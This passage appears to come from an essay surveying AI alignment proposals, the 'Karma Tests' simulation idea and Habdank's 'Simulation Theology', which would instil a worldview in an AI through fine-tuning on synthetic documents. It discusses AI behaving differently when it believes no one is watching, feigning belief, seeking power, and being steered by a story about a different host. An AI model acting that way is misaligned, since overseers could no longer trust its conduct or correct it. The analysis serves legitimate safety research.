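A 2025 forum proposal, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, aims to influence an AI that is certain that humans could never have won. It uses the term "Kingmaker Logic" for the mathematical and logical facts that determine who ends up ruling a universe. If those facts guarantee that humans always lose, no branch of the multiverse contains victorious humans who could reward the AI.

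The hosts would therefore simulate beings to whom these facts appear different. In the author's example, a group of old women rule a world by magic. Whenever one of them begins to work out that magic is impossible, the hosts edit her thoughts. If the women are kind to weaker beings, the hosts bring them into the real world and give them a generous share of its resources. If they are cruel, they become ordinary citizens with no reward. The hosts don't punish cruelty harshly, because they might be taking a similar test themselves.

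A real AI that knew about such tests couldn't be sure that its proof of humanity's weakness was sound, since somebody might have edited its reasoning. The author thinks this would give the AI only a very weak reason to be kind, but that being kind might require only 0.0000001% of the universe, or ten trillion stars if 10²² are in reach.

In the comments on *Karma Tests*, Matolcsi doubts that an AI could work out what such hosts want, since they might care about people, octopuses or rocks. The author suggests being kind to all weaker agents, because the universe has plenty of room. Matolcsi answers that there may not be room for everything that might count as an agent, or for every being that could exist but doesn't. An AI that mistrusts logic also can't assume that hosts with simple preferences are more likely than hosts with complicated ones. This is an extreme form of the many-gods objection,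 because the doubts that make the AI consider a host also remove its grounds for guessing what the host would reward.

Another commenter points out that a civilization that never had trouble with AI would have no reason to run these tests. The author replies that any group that feared losing a conflict completely might want to run them so that winners would be merciful.

### Simulation Theology

All these plans depend on what people will really do if they succeed. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, instead proposes training an AI on a worldview that makes it want to protect people, which wouldn't require anyone to run simulations.

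In this worldview, called Simulation Theology, our universe is a simulation run by a "Higher-Level Optimizer". The optimizer is training human minds, much as engineers often train robots in simulated worlds before using them in the real one. It needs people to live freely and in varied ways, because controlled lives would teach it little about human choices. An AI can't take humanity's place in this training. If people died out or lost their freedom, the optimizer might end the simulation, and the AI with it.

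Habdank wants this to give the AI three reasons to behave well: humanity is the purpose of the world, the AI's own existence depends on humanity, and the optimizer sees everything. He points to tests in which AI models behaved better when they believed someone was testing them. An AI that always believed in an observer would never think it could misbehave unseen.

Let *p* be the AI's credence in the worldview, *q* the probability that a harmful plan would make the optimizer intervene or end the simulation, *L* the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and *G* its gain from the plan. The AI should abandon the plan if

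*pqL* > *G*.

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 10%, *L* must be more than 1,000 times *G*. Human history contains much harm that didn't end the world, so *q* might be small. Habdank argues that the AI can't know how much harm the optimizer will tolerate and should therefore do none. But not knowing *q* is no reason to think it is large. The AI might also consider an optimizer that wants something else, such as more powerful AIs, and would end the simulation if people held those AIs back.

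In this worldview, shutting down one AI doesn't end the simulation, so an AI that holds this view has no reason to resist being switched off. The worldview includes no reward for the AI, because an AI that expected one might seek power to secure it. It also includes a rule that nobody can claim the optimizer's approval for anything, to stop the AI from appointing itself the optimizer's agent.

### What the tests would compare

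Nobody has trained a model on Simulation Theology. Habdank reports no results, but describes an experiment that would compare a model trained on the full worldview with the original model and with seven others trained on different material:

| Training material | What it would mean if this worked as well as the full worldview |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Any extra safety training would do |
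| An elaborate worldview unrelated to safety | The effect comes from having a story, whatever it says |
| An all-seeing observer with no consequences | Believing in an observer is enough |
| A threat of shutdown or punishment | Fear is enough |
| The AI's survival depends on human welfare, with no simulation | Shared interest is enough |
| A plain statement that human flourishing matters | The purpose is enough |
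| The same conduct stated as rules | The worldview adds nothing to the rules |

The main measures are how often the models act covertly, whether they accept being shut down, and whether they behave differently when they think no one is watching. Researchers would start by putting the material in a model's instructions, which requires no training and could be done now. They would then train models on it, look inside them for signs of the beliefs, and finally train models with the material included from the start.

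Researchers already have a method for the training stage, which is to fine-tune a model on synthetic documents. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes this as the current state of the art for instilling beliefs, such as a belief that nobody is monitoring the model in a certain setting. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use this kind of training to measure how much models act in order to be rewarded. They aim to find out what motivates a model, so their work doesn't show whether a belief about the whole universe would make one safer.

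### Teaching a belief because it is useful

The obvious ethical objection is that Simulation Theology is a "noble lie", a falsehood told for a good purpose. Habdank answers with four conditions. The worldview must not contradict any known fact. Its makers must tell the AI that they constructed the worldview and that its central claim is unproven. The AI must describe it honestly to anyone who asks, and the makers must publish it along with the evidence of its effects.

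These conditions rule out the crudest kind of deception. But many incompatible stories are also consistent with the known facts, including some in which the host rewards cruelty. Habdank chose this story because of the conduct it should produce, which isn't evidence that it is true.

An AI that weighed the evidence honestly would therefore probably think such a detailed story very unlikely, and the deterrent weakens as *p* falls. If *p* were one in a million and *q* were still 10%, *L* would have to be more than ten million times *G*. Habdank replies that deterrence doesn't require certainty, that experiments can measure how much honesty weakens the effect, and that the sense of purpose should matter more than the threat. But an AI that already cares about people may not need the story.

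He also discusses how the belief could do harm. The AI might decide that suffering is useful training for humanity and stop trying to prevent it. It might only pretend to believe, or it might stop believing after thinking it over and conclude that its makers had deceived it. The same training could instill a worldview that justified hurting people, which is one reason he wants developers to publish whatever they teach. And if AIs can have interests, threatening them with the end of the world might wrong them.

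An AI that changed its conduct because of a tiny chance of an enormous loss would also be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Anyone could try to control it by describing a different host with worse punishments. Habdank's rule that no message from the optimizer can authorize an action protects an AI against people who claim to speak for the optimizer, but much less against someone who persuades it that the world has a different host.
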